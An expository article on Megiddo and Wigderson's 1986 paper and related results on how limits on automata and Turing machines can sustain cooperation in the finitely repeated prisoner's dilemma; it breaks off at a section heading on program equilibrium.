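# Megiddo and Wigderson's "On Play by Means of Computing Machines" (1986) and cooperation between programs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

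## Why a known last round destroys cooperation, and how small automata restore it

Nimrod Megiddo and Avi Wigderson presented *On Play by Means of Computing Machines* (1986), a game theory paper on the prisoner's dilemma, at a conference on reasoning about knowledge. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When the same two players meet for a fixed number of rounds, and both know the number, ordinary game theory predicts betrayal in every round. In Megiddo and Wigderson's version, each player picks a computing machine of limited size before the game starts, and the two machines then play all the rounds. They argued that limiting the machines' size can restore nearly full cooperation.

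Megiddo and Wigderson's paper appeared a year after a result by the game theorist Abraham Neyman, who had used a much simpler kind of machine. Neyman's machines are easier to start with, because analyzing them takes little more than the game's payoffs and some counting.

### A game with a known end

In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

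| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both players therefore defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. Joint defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

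Repetition lets players threaten to punish defection. A player can adopt grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until the opponent defects and then defecting in every later round. If the game has no known end, a player who defects against this strategy loses all the cooperation that would have followed, and two players who both use it can go on cooperating indefinitely.

Now suppose both players know that the game lasts exactly n rounds. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives the standard argument that they will always defect. Game theorists call it backward induction because it runs from the last round to the first. In round n, neither player can be punished later, so both defect. Both can foresee this, and nothing they do in round n − 1 will change it, so they defect in round n − 1 as well. The same reasoning applies to round n − 2 and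 every earlier round, however large n is.

Every Nash equilibrium of the n-round game produces defection in every round, even though Nash equilibrium assumes less than backward induction does. Backward induction supposes that the players would act sensibly at every point of the game, including points that actual play never reaches. A Nash equilibrium permits threats that a player would regret carrying out, but such threats cannot sustain cooperation here. Suppose that in some Nash equilibrium somebody sometimes cooperates, and consider the last round in which this happens with positive probability. A player who cooperates there could instead defect from that round to the end. This would gain points in that round, and no later punishment could cancel the gain, because both players were already going to defect in all later rounds for 1 point each, and a player who defects never gets less than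 1. The player would therefore do better by deviating, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, adds that the same result holds for the broader notions of equilibrium in which players receive correlated signals or communicate.

In experiments, however, people quite often cooperate throughout, as Halpern (2008) points out in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*. Halpern finds it hard to call them irrational when they do so much better than the supposedly rational players who always defect.

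### What the last defection is worth

The whole collapse starts from a small gain. Write T for the payoff from defecting alone, R for joint cooperation and P for joint defection, so that here T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. Suppose the opponent uses grim trigger, and a player cooperates up to some round t, defects there for the first time, and then keeps defecting, which is the best reply to an opponent who will never cooperate again. Compared with cooperating to the end, the player gains T − R once and loses R − P in each of the n − t rounds that remain:

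(T − R) − (n − t)(R − P)

With the payoffs above this comes to 2 − 2(n − t). It is positive only when t = n.

In a ten-round game against grim trigger, full cooperation earns 30 points. A player who first defects in round 10 earns nine times 3 plus 5, or 32. Defecting first in round 9 earns eight times 3, then 5, then 1, which is 30 again. Starting in round 8 earns 28, and defecting from the first round earns 14. The only profitable deviation is therefore to defect in round 10, which gains 2 points, and a player can do this only by knowing when the tenth round has come.

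### Machines that cannot count to ten

A machine game turns this into a question about memory. Each player chooses one machine, and the machines then play all n rounds. The players can reason without limit when they choose, but they cannot intervene afterwards.

The simplest machine of this kind is a finite automaton, whose only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. Neyman defines it by four things: a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule that assigns a move to each state, and a rule that gives the next state from the present state and the opponent's last move. Its size is the number of its states. Grim trigger needs two. In the first the automaton cooperates, and it stays there as long as the opponent cooperates. A defection sends it to the second state, where it defects and from which it never returns. (A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer,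 also has a fixed number of internal states, but it has in addition an unlimited tape on which it can write symbols and read them back.)

An automaton needs at least ten states, one for each round, to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth against an opponent who has cooperated all along. Because the opponent's move is the same every time, each state always leads to the same next state. If the automaton entered any state twice during the first nine rounds, it would keep looping through cooperating states for as long as the opponent cooperated, and would never defect. The first nine states must therefore all be different, and the tenth must differ from those nine because the automaton defects in it.

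If automata may have at most nine states, the deviation worth 2 points is no longer available. A nine-state automaton can still defect first in round 9, but this only ties with full cooperation, and defecting any earlier scores less. If both players choose grim trigger, neither can gain by switching to another permitted machine, and they cooperate for all ten rounds. Aaronson states the general rule that cooperation is an equilibrium again when the automata have at least two states but fewer states than there are rounds. An automaton with one state can only cooperate always or defect always, so it cannot punish defection, and the players face the ordinary dilemma again. Even within these limits, two machines that always defect are still best replies to each other, so cooperation is not guaranteed.

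Tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move, is less reliable here than grim trigger. The lecture slides *Rationality and Complexity* list it as an equilibrium whenever the automata have at least 2 and fewer than n states. That is correct if a lone defector gets 4 points, as in Aaronson's version of the game, but it can fail if the defector gets 5. Suppose a five-state automaton repeats a cycle of four cooperations and one defection against tit-for-tat in a ten-round game. It gets 5 points in round 5 and nothing in round 6, when tit-for-tat retaliates. Mutual cooperation resumes in round 7, and the automaton gets 5 points again in round 10, for a total of 31, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. Its cycle places a defection in the last round even though it has too few states to count ten rounds. This works only because tit-for-tat returns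 to cooperation after retaliating, which grim trigger never does.

*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Mor and Rosenschein, makes counting difficult by limiting time instead of states. In their model each comparison takes a player at least one tick of the clock, and grim trigger already uses one comparison per round to check the opponent's move. A player who also checks a counter against the length of the game misses a move, and an opponent using grim trigger reacts as it would to a defection. Again, only a last-round deviation could raise a player's payoff, and timing it requires the extra comparison that triggers the punishment.

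### Automata with more states than rounds

Limiting automata to fewer states than there are rounds is a severe restriction. In a ten-round game, a computer that cannot count to ten is a poor model of a serious player, and once a tenth state is allowed, grim trigger against itself is no longer an equilibrium. Neyman (1985), in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, showed that cooperation survives under far looser limits. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, states the result for a game of n rounds and any positive integer k. If both players use automata whose permitted number of states lies between n^(1/k) and n^k, there is an equilibrium in which each earns an average of more than 3 − 1/k per round, provided the game is long enough. A larger k widens the range of sizes and brings the payoff closer to 3, but the required length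 of the game also depends on k. For k = 3 and n = 1,000, the limits are 10 states and a billion states, and the average payoff is above 2⅔ if 1,000 rounds are enough.

Machines near the upper end of that range have enough states to count to 1,000 a million times over, but they can't defect in the last round because they need those states for something else. In Neyman's equilibrium, each player uses a mixed strategy, picking a machine at random according to fixed probabilities. The two machines spend the first rounds exchanging what are in effect passwords, made of cooperations and defections; d rounds allow 2^d different passwords. Each machine then has to confirm the other's password. Since neither player knows which password the other machine will send, each machine needs states for all of them. If both machines succeed, they cooperate for the rest of the long game, and if one fails, the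 other defects from then on. The slides describe a similar, later proof in which the machines exchange a "business card" at the start and must reproduce both cards between stretches of cooperation to show that they still have them in memory.

A simplified case shows why defecting in the last round lowers a machine's average score. Suppose the game has 100 rounds, there are 1,000 equally likely passwords, and each machine has just enough states to answer them, one for each password. That is ten times as many states as it needs to count to 100. But to defect in the last round after one particular password, the machine needs a counter of about 100 states attached to that password, and adding it means giving up the ability to answer about 100 others. The machine then gains 2 points with probability 1/1,000. With probability of about 1/10, it receives a password it can no longer answer, and its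 score drops from 3 points a round to 1 for almost the entire game, a loss of nearly 200 points. On average, the machine gains 0.002 points from the change and loses about 20.

Limiting the size of the automata restores cooperation only if the limit is low enough. An automaton with a separate state for every possible sequence of the opponent's moves can carry out any strategy. For an n-round game it needs 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1 states, or 1,023 for ten rounds. A limit that high excludes no strategy, so the players defect in every round, as in the ordinary game. Neyman proves that in repeated games generally, if the permitted sizes grow exponentially with the number of rounds, at a fast enough rate, the equilibrium payoffs are those of the unrestricted game. When n is large, a limit of n^k for any fixed k is far below such exponential sizes.

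Neyman's players are fully rational. They know the game and maximize their payoffs, and the limit applies only to the machines they may choose. They can use any number of states up to that limit without penalty, whereas players in a model Ariel Rubinstein published in 1986 prefer a smaller machine to a larger one. The textbook chapter *Complexity Considerations in Repeated Games* treats the two approaches as separate strands of research, and identifies supporting cooperation in the finite game as the main aim of work with an externally imposed limit.

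The theorem is not a very convincing account of why people cooperate. Halpern objects that the equilibrium strategies are complicated and require large automata, which is not how anyone seems to play a ten-round game in a laboratory. Mor and Rosenschein object to the method, which gets cooperation by "exhausting" the machine with a pattern so intricate that following it takes up all its capacity. Such a pattern collapses as soon as there is noise, because one misread move in the exchange of passwords would set off defection for the rest of the game. Neither objection shows an error in the mathematics, and the first is weaker if the players are machines.

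Finite automata, though, are a poor model of real machines. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, call them "a very weak form of computation" and note that people in business and finance work out their strategies with powerful computers. The argument depends on counting rounds, which automata do poorly. An automaton needs a thousand states to wait for round 1,000 against a steady cooperator. A Turing machine can write the round number on its tape in binary, where 1,000 takes ten digits, and needs only a handful of internal states to add one after each round. A limit on states that keeps an automaton from counting therefore doesn't stop a Turing machine. Megiddo and Wigderson nevertheless kept the limit on states, gave the machines a tape, and argued that near-full cooperation is still an equilibrium.

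## The 1986 paper: Turing machines with a limited number of states

Megiddo and Wigderson presented their paper in March 1986 at the first Conference on Theoretical Aspects of Reasoning about Knowledge in Monterey, California. Nimrod Megiddo has published on algorithms and game theory, and EconPapers' *Details about Nimrod Megiddo* lists his workplace as the IBM Research Division. Avi Wigderson is a complexity theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

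Chen, Tang and Wang (2017), in *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, credit the paper with two results. If the machines can be any size, then in a finitely repeated game some Turing machine can always play a best response to any given machine. If their size is limited, cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can be "approximately sustained", but only "under a certain hypothesis". Chen and colleagues' summary includes neither the hypothesis nor the proof. The derivations below are reconstructed from standard facts about Turing machines. They show how a limit on states can produce these effects and where a hypothesis might be needed, but the 1986 proofs may differ.

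### What the machines read, and what they lack

A Turing machine follows a table. For each internal state and each symbol the machine may read on its tape, the table gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and the next state. Mor and Rosenschein describe the 1986 machines as having a bounded number of states. Limiting the states does not itself limit time or tape, and Chen and colleagues object that a general Turing machine can compute for arbitrarily long and use arbitrarily large storage, which no real player can do.

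To play a repeated game, the machine also needs a way to receive the opponent's moves and make its own. In Chen and colleagues' version, it receives the whole history of play as input before each move, with 1 for every cooperation and 0 for every defection. Before round t the history is 2(t − 1) digits long, so the machine can compute the current round from the input's length, but the history does not contain n, the number of the last round.

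With unlimited time, a machine might compute forever and never move. No general procedure can tell in advance whether a Turing machine will stop, so the rules must either admit only machines that always reach a decision or assign a move to those that don't. Chen and colleagues assign a move in their time-limited game, where a machine that runs out of steps defects.

The rules must also specify whether the machines receive n. Suppose for now that the players know n when they choose their machines, but each machine starts with a blank tape. A machine can then use n only if its player has built the number into its table.

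### Why unlimited size brings defection back

A fixed opposing machine's moves over n rounds depend only on the moves it receives, so at least one of the 2^n sequences of moves that a player could send it earns the highest total. Chen and colleagues note that a player can store that sequence and play it out, using at most one state per round. Finding the sequence may be very hard, but the player does this before the game, and the model places no limit on that work.

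If machine size is unlimited, cooperation collapses as it does in ordinary play, because a player can always gain by switching to a machine that defects from the last cooperative round, t, onward. The player can build this machine by adding a counter and the number t to the old one, which increases its size by roughly the amount needed to store them. A limit on size can protect cooperation only if it rules out that addition.

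### Counting is cheap, but n has to come from somewhere

Because a Turing machine can keep count on its tape, even a small one can delay its first defection for longer than any practical game could last. But to defect in exactly round n, it must compare its count with n. The tape starts blank, and an opponent that keeps cooperating makes the same move every round, so n must come from the machine's own table, and the obstacle is now the amount of information needed to specify n.

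The Kolmogorov complexity of a number is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Chen and colleagues treat limits on a Turing machine's size as limits on Kolmogorov complexity. The number 2^999 is enormous but has low complexity, because a short program can print its binary form, a one followed by 999 zeros. If a thousand coin tosses supply the digits instead, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the digits themselves. The choice of programming language changes the complexity of any number by at most a fixed amount, since an interpreter can run programs written in one language in another.

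A count of machines shows how rare the easy numbers are. As an illustration, take machines that use two symbols and have s states, plus a separate halting state. The table has 2s entries. Each entry combines one of 2 symbols, one of 2 directions and one of s + 1 next states, which makes 4(s + 1) possibilities. There are therefore at most

(4(s + 1))^(2s)

different machines. For s = 62 this is 252^124, or about 2^989. There are 2^999 numbers with exactly a thousand binary digits, and a machine that starts on a blank tape produces at most one number. Fewer than one in 900 of these numbers can come from a 62-state machine. With 63 states the formula gives 2^1008, which is more than the number of targets, and the count no longer excludes anything. Machines that play a game need extra conventions for reading and making moves, which would shift these figures without changing the reasoning.

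### From a hard number to an equilibrium

Let both players choose grim trigger, and let n be a number that no permitted machine can specify. Grim trigger cooperates until its opponent defects, so a permitted machine's table alone determines the round, if any, in which it first defects. By the deviation formula, defecting first in round t changes the player's total by 2 − 2(n − t), which is positive only for t = n. No permitted machine first defects in round n, so none does better than grim trigger. Choosing at random among machines doesn't help, because the average total cannot exceed the best machine's total. Both players cooperate to the end, and with 62 states this works for more than 99.8 percent of the thousand-digit values of n.

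Other payoffs can make more rounds dangerous. With T for the payoff from defecting alone, R for joint cooperation and P for joint defection, an early defection pays whenever

n − t < (T − R)/(R − P)

If joint defection had a payoff of 2.5 instead of 1, the right-hand side would be 4, and a player could profit by first defecting in any of the rounds n, n − 1, n − 2 and n − 3. All four rounds would have to be too hard for the machines to find. Rounds close to a hard one are nearly as hard to find, because a machine that first defects in round n − 3 needs only about three more states to cooperate for three more rounds and defect in round n. If no 62-state machine can find round n, then no machine with about 59 states can find round n − 3.

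Most long numbers are hard to specify, but no general procedure can determine which ones are. If a program could decide, for every number and every s, whether some s-state machine produces that number, a slightly longer program could search for the first number that no s-state machine produces, and print it. For large enough s, that program would itself fit into a machine with fewer than s states, which is a contradiction. Grim trigger is an equilibrium whenever the machines have too few states to produce n, whether or not anyone can verify this. But players may have no way to work out that no better machine exists, even if that is their reason for choosing grim trigger.

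### When the last round is easy to describe

Now let the game last 2^999 rounds, and suppose that 62 states are enough to recognize the last one. Grim trigger against itself is no longer an equilibrium, since a machine that defects in the final round gains 2 points. One might expect backward induction to continue from there, with each player defecting one round earlier than the other until neither cooperates.

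The undercutting stops early because each step back requires a machine that first defects exactly one round sooner, and there are only about 2^989 machines for 2^999 rounds. Counting backward from the end, we therefore soon reach a round r in which no permitted machine would first defect against a steady cooperator. Suppose both players choose a machine that cooperates through round r, defects from round r + 1 to the end, and answers any earlier defection with permanent defection.

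A player facing this machine has four ways to deviate:

- Defecting first in round r would gain 2 points, but no permitted machine does it.
- Defecting first in round r − 1 earns 5 instead of 3 in that round and 1 instead of 3 in the next, which is a tie.
- Defecting any earlier loses points.
- Cooperating in round r + 1 earns 0 instead of 1.

The pair is therefore an equilibrium. The final stretch of defection takes up less than 1/900 of the game and lowers each player's payoff by at most 2 points per round, so the average payoff is above 2.997. Cooperation is approximate here, as in Chen and colleagues' account of the 1986 result, but their account does not show that Megiddo and Wigderson reached it this way.

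The argument requires a machine that first defects in round r + 1 but also punishes any earlier defection by its opponent, all within the state limit. An automaton can do both without extra states, because every transition that follows an opponent's defection can lead to the state in which the automaton defects, and it can stay there. A Turing machine might need another state or two, depending on how it reads moves. The state limit could then allow a machine that first defects in round r + 1 and ignores its opponent, but not one that also punishes. A full proof would have to choose rules that prevent this, or assume that it doesn't happen.

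### Supplying n to the machines

If each machine instead starts with n written on its tape, a small fixed routine can identify the last round by comparing the count of rounds with that number, however irregular its digits. Once the limit on states is high enough to allow this routine, grim trigger cannot sustain full cooperation for any n.

Near-full cooperation is still possible when the machines receive n as input, provided that there are still far fewer machines than rounds. Writing n on the tape doesn't increase the number of machines. For any given n, each machine still has at most one round in which it would first defect against a steady cooperator, so some round r near the end is still unreachable, and the same construction applies. However, the input does rule out cooperation in the very last rounds.

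Mor and Rosenschein's time-limited game also supplies n as an input, but the designer of the strategy doesn't know n beforehand. A designer with infinite time and memory could write a separate strategy for every possible length and have the program jump to the right one when the game begins, so Mor and Rosenschein require either design time or memory to be finite. Their program can read n but loses a move if it stops to check it, whereas a Turing machine with unlimited time between moves can check n every round without losing a move.

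A machine could also get n from its opponent's play. If one machine opened the game by spelling out the thousand digits of n, cooperating for 1 and defecting for 0, the other could copy them onto its tape, which uses no states, and then defect in the last round. Grim trigger reveals nothing about n, because it cooperates in every round until someone defects. In any equilibrium that begins with an exchange of signals, the signals must not help a machine find the end of the game.

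### Machines with room to spare

The argument so far works only for very small machines, because the number of possible machines has to be small compared with n. So s must stay below roughly log n/(2 log log n), with logarithms to base 2. In a game of a billion rounds, the illustrative formula allows three states, which give about 16.8 million machines and an average payoff of at least 2.96. Four states already give 25.6 billion machines, more than there are rounds. A limit of three states is unrealistically low for a computer program, and Neyman's password argument for automata works even with limits far above the number of rounds.

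Chen and colleagues report that Lacôte (2005) later showed that cooperation is sustainable if and only if the Kolmogorov complexity of one player's strategy is substantially smaller than n, the number of rounds. That strategy's description can therefore be far longer than n written in binary. A machine that large can easily store n, so the equilibrium must give it something else to store.

Neyman's passwords suggest how a limit on states can sustain cooperation. In a game of a million rounds with machines of up to 460 states, the same formula gives a description of just under 10,000 bits, while the number one million takes only 20 binary digits. Suppose both machines must open with the same patternless sequence of nearly 10,000 moves, and defect forever if the other departs from it. Playing the sequence uses up almost the whole description but only one percent of the game, so the average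 payoff would stay at about 2.98 even if every move in the sequence were a joint defection. If descriptions could run to a million bits, a sequence long enough to fill them would last the entire game and leave no rounds for cooperation.

The word "almost" is the weak point in this argument. A million is an easy number to describe, so a few spare states might be enough to recognize the last round, and a deviating machine can free some states by no longer checking the opponent's sequence. With automata, one can count the states a task requires and show that none are left over. For Turing machines, no general procedure finds the smallest machine that recites a given sequence, and a cleverer table might always free enough states to store n. This version of the argument therefore has to assume that some opening sequence fits within the limit when the machine also checks the opponent's moves, but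 not when it also stores the last round. Megiddo and Wigderson may have made an assumption of this kind, but Chen and colleagues describe their hypothesis in only one sentence, which isn't enough to tell.

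## Later results on machines that play repeated games

Later researchers worked out how large the machines can be before near-full cooperation stops being an equilibrium. Others limited time or memory instead of size, or let players use as much memory as they liked but reduced their payoffs for using more.

### How large the machines can be

Finite automata can cooperate in equilibrium even when the limit on their number of states is very high. Neyman credits Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis (1994) with a theorem that covers joint cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A long enough game has an equilibrium with average payoffs close to 3 each, provided that the smaller of the two automata has a subexponential number of states. The logarithm of a subexponential number becomes negligible compared with the number of rounds, n, as the game gets longer. A limit of 2^√n states qualifies,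 and in a game of 10,000 rounds it allows 2^100 states, or about 10^30, whereas a limit of n³ would allow 10^12.

Neyman's *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1998) describes the full range of equilibrium payoffs. As the game gets longer, they come to include every pair of averages that a mixture of the four outcomes can produce, provided each player gets at least the 1 point available from always defecting. Cooperation is only one of these possibilities, so the theorem allows it but does not predict it. If both players cooperate in half the rounds and the same player defects alone in the other half, they average 4 and 1.5 points, and an equilibrium can come close to those averages too.

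Limiting the states of only one automaton is enough to sustain cooperation for nearly the whole game, even though the other can count to the last round. Suppose that in a ten-round game player 1 can have at most seven states and player 2 can have any number. Player 1 chooses grim trigger. Player 2 chooses an automaton that cooperates for nine rounds, defects in the tenth, and answers any earlier defection with permanent defection. Player 1 scores 27 and player 2 scores 32, which is the most anyone can get against grim trigger. Player 1 would gain by defecting first in round 8, 9 or 10, but that takes at least eight states. Defecting first in round 7 earns 8 points over the last four rounds instead of 9, and starting earlier is worse. The pair is therefore an equilibrium. In a longer game of n rounds, with player 1 limited to n − 3 states, player 2 gains only 2 points over full cooperation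 and player 1 loses only 3.

The threshold is much lower for Turing machines than for automata. Lacôte's 2005 condition is that the Kolmogorov complexity of one player's strategy be substantially smaller than the number of rounds. In a game of 10,000 rounds, the strategy's shortest description must be well under 10,000 bits, while an automaton with 10^30 states could take more than 10^30 bits to describe. The tape probably accounts for much of the difference, because a Turing machine can copy any password onto it with the same few states. Lacôte's condition also restricts only one player, and Chen and colleagues mention no unproved hypothesis of the kind they attach to the 1986 result.

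### Games that never end

In a game of n rounds, a player can store a best response as a list of n moves, but in an endless game the best response may be an infinite list that no program can produce. Fortnow and Whang describe two computable strategies that Vicki Knoblauch constructed in 1994 for the endless prisoner's dilemma, where players care about their long-run average payoff. One strategy has no best response, because for any reply there is a better one, while the other has a best response that no Turing machine can play.

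The following machine illustrates how this can happen, although Knoblauch's construction may differ. Suppose all computer programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The machine treats the opponent's move in round 2^p as an answer to question p, with cooperation standing for 1 and defection for 0. The answer is wrong if program p, given the number p as input, eventually prints that same digit. It is right if the program prints anything else or runs forever. The machine checks the answers by running the programs for longer and longer. It cooperates until it finds a wrong answer or the opponent defects in a round between questions, and then it defects forever.

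A list of right answers exists, because at least one of the two digits is right for every program. A player who gives those answers averages 3 points, since the questions become too rare to affect the average. But if a Turing machine could give them all, some program p would compute the whole list, printing the answer to each question when given its number. Given p, it would print its own answer to question p, which makes that answer wrong. The quiz machine would eventually detect the wrong answer, and from then on the player would get at most 1 point per round.

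Fortnow and Whang prove a stronger result. Their opponent runs in polynomial time, so it computes before each move for at most a fixed power of the round number, yet no computable reply comes close to the best one. This remains true if a player gets a grace period, meaning that each reply is compared only with strategies that make the same opening moves. The quiz machine would not be enough to prove this, because once it has started its permanent punishment, the best response still available is to always defect, which any program can do.

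Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, reached a similar conclusion for games in which later rounds count for less. They started from the fact that every automaton has an automaton as a best response, which a Turing machine can always find but an automaton may not. Letting the players use Turing machines does not solve the problem, because in many discounted games, including the prisoner's dilemma, some Turing machine strategies have no Turing machine as a best response. The practical loss from using a Turing machine is small when discounting is heavy. If each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the rounds after the hundredth together carry less than 0.003 percent of the total weight, so a machine that stores the first 100 moves of a best response loses almost nothing.

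These results leave the 1986 claim intact, because it concerns games of known length, where a player can try every possible sequence of moves.

### Limits on time and memory

For a game of 100 rounds, trying every sequence of moves would take about 10^30 games. Chen and colleagues asked whether a faster method exists when the opponent must run in polynomial time. They posed the problem as a yes-or-no question: can any strategy score at least a target k against a given machine in a given number of rounds?

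They proved that this question is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly, meaning in polynomial time. Here one can check a proposed list of moves by playing it against the machine and adding up the points. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

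The proof starts from satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether the variables of a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Chen and colleagues turn the formula into an opponent that reads the player's first moves as settings of the variables. If those settings make the formula true, the opponent cooperates in all later rounds, and otherwise it defects.

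In a game of 200 rounds, a player can use the first 100 moves to choose settings for a formula's 100 variables, while the opponent defects and reads them. If the settings satisfy the formula, the opponent cooperates for the remaining 100 rounds, and the player can collect at least 500 points by defecting. Otherwise the opponent keeps defecting, and the player gets at most 200. Anyone who could tell whether 500 points are attainable could therefore tell whether the formula has a solution. No fast method can do this for all such opponents unless P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP has a fast method.

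Finding the moves is not much harder than answering the yes-or-no question. A player with a fast way to answer it could first find the highest attainable score, then choose the moves one by one, each time picking a move that still allows that score.

The difficulty of computing a best response is not enough alone to sustain cooperation. Chen and colleagues designed their opponents to make a best response hard to find, whereas the best response to grim trigger is obvious. The 1986 model also lets players search for a best response for as long as they like before the game.

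When strategies have limited memory, a best response can be hard to carry out as well as to find. Chen and colleagues give each strategy a fixed number of bits, which it updates after every move by the opponent, and count both those bits and the length of its program toward its size. Finding a best response is then PSPACE-complete, or as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Under a standard conjecture about memory, some strategies also have no best response of comparable size. Such a strategy simulates a computation that involves many choices and uses the opponent's moves to decide them. It cooperates only if the computation succeeds, so the opponent must make all the right choices.

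Chen and colleagues left open which memory limits would sustain cooperation in a game of known length. In endless games, they found that raising a limit on time or memory can create some equilibria and destroy others. For example, a strategy might let its opponent choose in the first round between an easy game with a modest payoff and a quiz with a higher one. Players whose machines cannot solve the quiz choose the easy game, and this is an equilibrium. If they had more computing power, they would switch to the quiz.

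### Charging for memory

In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) studied the infinitely repeated game and set no limit on the size of the machines. He assumed that players choosing between machines with the same average payoff prefer the one with fewer states, because each state takes effort to maintain. Even this weak preference rules out full cooperation. If both players use grim trigger, neither machine ever enters its punishing state, so each player prefers to remove it. That leaves a machine that always cooperates, which the opponent can exploit.

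In Rubinstein's model, a machine can keep a threat only if it also uses the states that carry out the threat in ordinary play. For example, two machines can take turns defecting while the other cooperates, which with the payoffs used here gives each player an average of 2.5 instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. Each machine then regularly uses the state in which it defects.

A penalty for memory can also have the opposite effect. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) consider a game of N rounds in which a machine receives the opponent's previous move as input. Tit-for-tat only has to copy that move, so it needs no memory and incurs no penalty. It therefore has no unused state to remove, unlike in Rubinstein's model, where it needs two states and one would go unused and be removed.

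In Halpern and Pass's example, joint cooperation pays 3 each, joint defection −3 each, and a lone defection 5 to the defector and −5 to the other player. Against tit-for-tat, the best plan is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2 points. But this requires the machine to keep track of the round number, and any use of memory costs at least α. Payoffs in round m are multiplied by δ^m, where δ is between 0.5 and 1, so the gain is worth only 2δ^N at the start. If

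α ≥ 2δ^N

the deviation does not pay. With δ = 0.9 and a charge of 0.01, this holds for every game of at least 51 rounds.

A player might try to avoid the charge for memory by defecting at random, hoping to defect first in the last round. A machine without memory cannot tell round N from round N − 1, so it is at least as likely to defect first by round N − 1 as in round N. Defecting first in round N − 1 gains 2 points and then loses at least 6 when tit-for-tat retaliates. With δ above 0.5, the expected loss outweighs the expected gain, so tit-for-tat against itself is an equilibrium for any N above 2 that meets the condition on α.

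The explanation is much simpler than Neyman's passwords, but it depends on choosing the right costs. Halpern and Pass concede that a suitable set of costs could make almost any strategy optimal. They reply that people do keep strategies they know to be imperfect because changing them takes effort. They also suggest testing whether players behave differently when shown a counter with the number of rounds remaining.

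Rubinstein later came to doubt that trouble with counting explains cooperation at all. He expected people to keep cooperating even in a short game with plenty of time to think, because he saw backward induction as a mathematical tool rather than part of ordinary reasoning. If players cooperated just as much when given a counter to track the rounds, that would support his view and weaken the machine models as accounts of human behavior, but it would not affect the theorems about machines.

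### What noise does to the equilibria

Mor and Rosenschein cite the 1986 paper when they criticize machine models, but they say only that such models "usually" get cooperation by exhausting the machines. Whether their objection about noise applies to Turing machines depends on which equilibrium the players use.

If n is too hard for the permitted machines to specify, both players can use grim trigger without any complicated pattern. Noise is still harmful, because grim trigger never returns to cooperation after it registers a defection. If one move in a hundred rounds is misread on average, cooperation has only about a 37 percent chance of lasting 100 rounds. Milder punishments might fix this, but they could also make some early defections profitable. Mor and Rosenschein's equilibrium also relies on grim trigger, so it has the same weakness. They suggest that letting players leave a partner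 and find another would make the game less vulnerable to noise.

The objection is much more serious for an equilibrium in which a long opening sequence fills the machines' descriptions. In the earlier example, a game of a million rounds opens with nearly 10,000 patternless moves. To tolerate noise, the machines would have to overlook errors in, say, one percent of the sequence, or about 100 moves. A player could then leave 20 of the moves out of the machine's table and store the number of rounds in the space they were meant to fill. The machine would pass the opening test and defect in the last round.

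### Buying a larger machine

A fixed limit on size also does not explain why a player could not get a larger machine. If storing n takes one more state and gains 2 points, a player will add the state whenever the deduction for it is less than 2 points.

The objection has two good replies for automata. If one player upgrades, this does little harm as long as the other's automaton stays subexponential, as in the ten-round example. If both upgrade, they need exponentially many states before the limit stops mattering. The objection is stronger for Turing machines. By Lacôte's criterion, cooperation in a game of 1,000 rounds is at risk once both players can use descriptions of about 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is far less than any ordinary computer can store. The players would need an outside rule or a real penalty to keep their programs small, or a way to show each other how small they are,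 as when programs can read each other's source code.

A larger machine does not always give a player much advantage. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match, the other if they differ. Neyman recounts Elchanan Ben-Porath's result on automata that play this game endlessly. A player with m states can choose a long random sequence and repeat it, and an opponent whose number of states is subexponential in m gains almost nothing in the long run. To win nearly every round, the opponent needs somewhat more than 2^m states, or over 10^30 against a 100-state automaton.

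Li and Deng's *Will AI Trade?* (2025) models AI agents as players who commit to a sequence of moves that eventually repeats, and measures computing power by the length of the repeating part. Each agent must use the full length available to it. Li and Deng prove that the agents can approach an equilibrium in every finite two-player game if their lengths grow without limit and stay nearly equal but never exactly equal, but that some games have no such equilibrium if the lengths are exactly equal.

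In matching pennies, if both players' sequences of moves repeat every 100 rounds, either player can choose a sequence that beats the other's in every round, so one of them always has a reason to change. If one sequence repeats every 100 rounds and the other every 101, each move in one meets each move in the other equally often. Neither player can then line up replies to the other's moves, and if both sequences have nearly equal numbers of heads and tails, neither player has much to gain by changing. But if players may also use sequences shorter than the longest their computing power allows, the game has no equilibrium.

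Li and Deng interpret the lack of an equilibrium as trade, because the agents keep adjusting their strategies. Their result does not apply to cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because their agents cannot react to each other's moves and so cannot punish a defection. Defecting in every round is then the best reply to any sequence of moves, whatever the difference in computing power.

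## From machines that see moves to programs that read each other

In program equilibrium, each program receives its opponent's source code as input, so unlike Li and Deng's agents, it can react to its opponent, even before the first move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of such programs, and it makes cooperation possible in a one-round prisoner's dilemma.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

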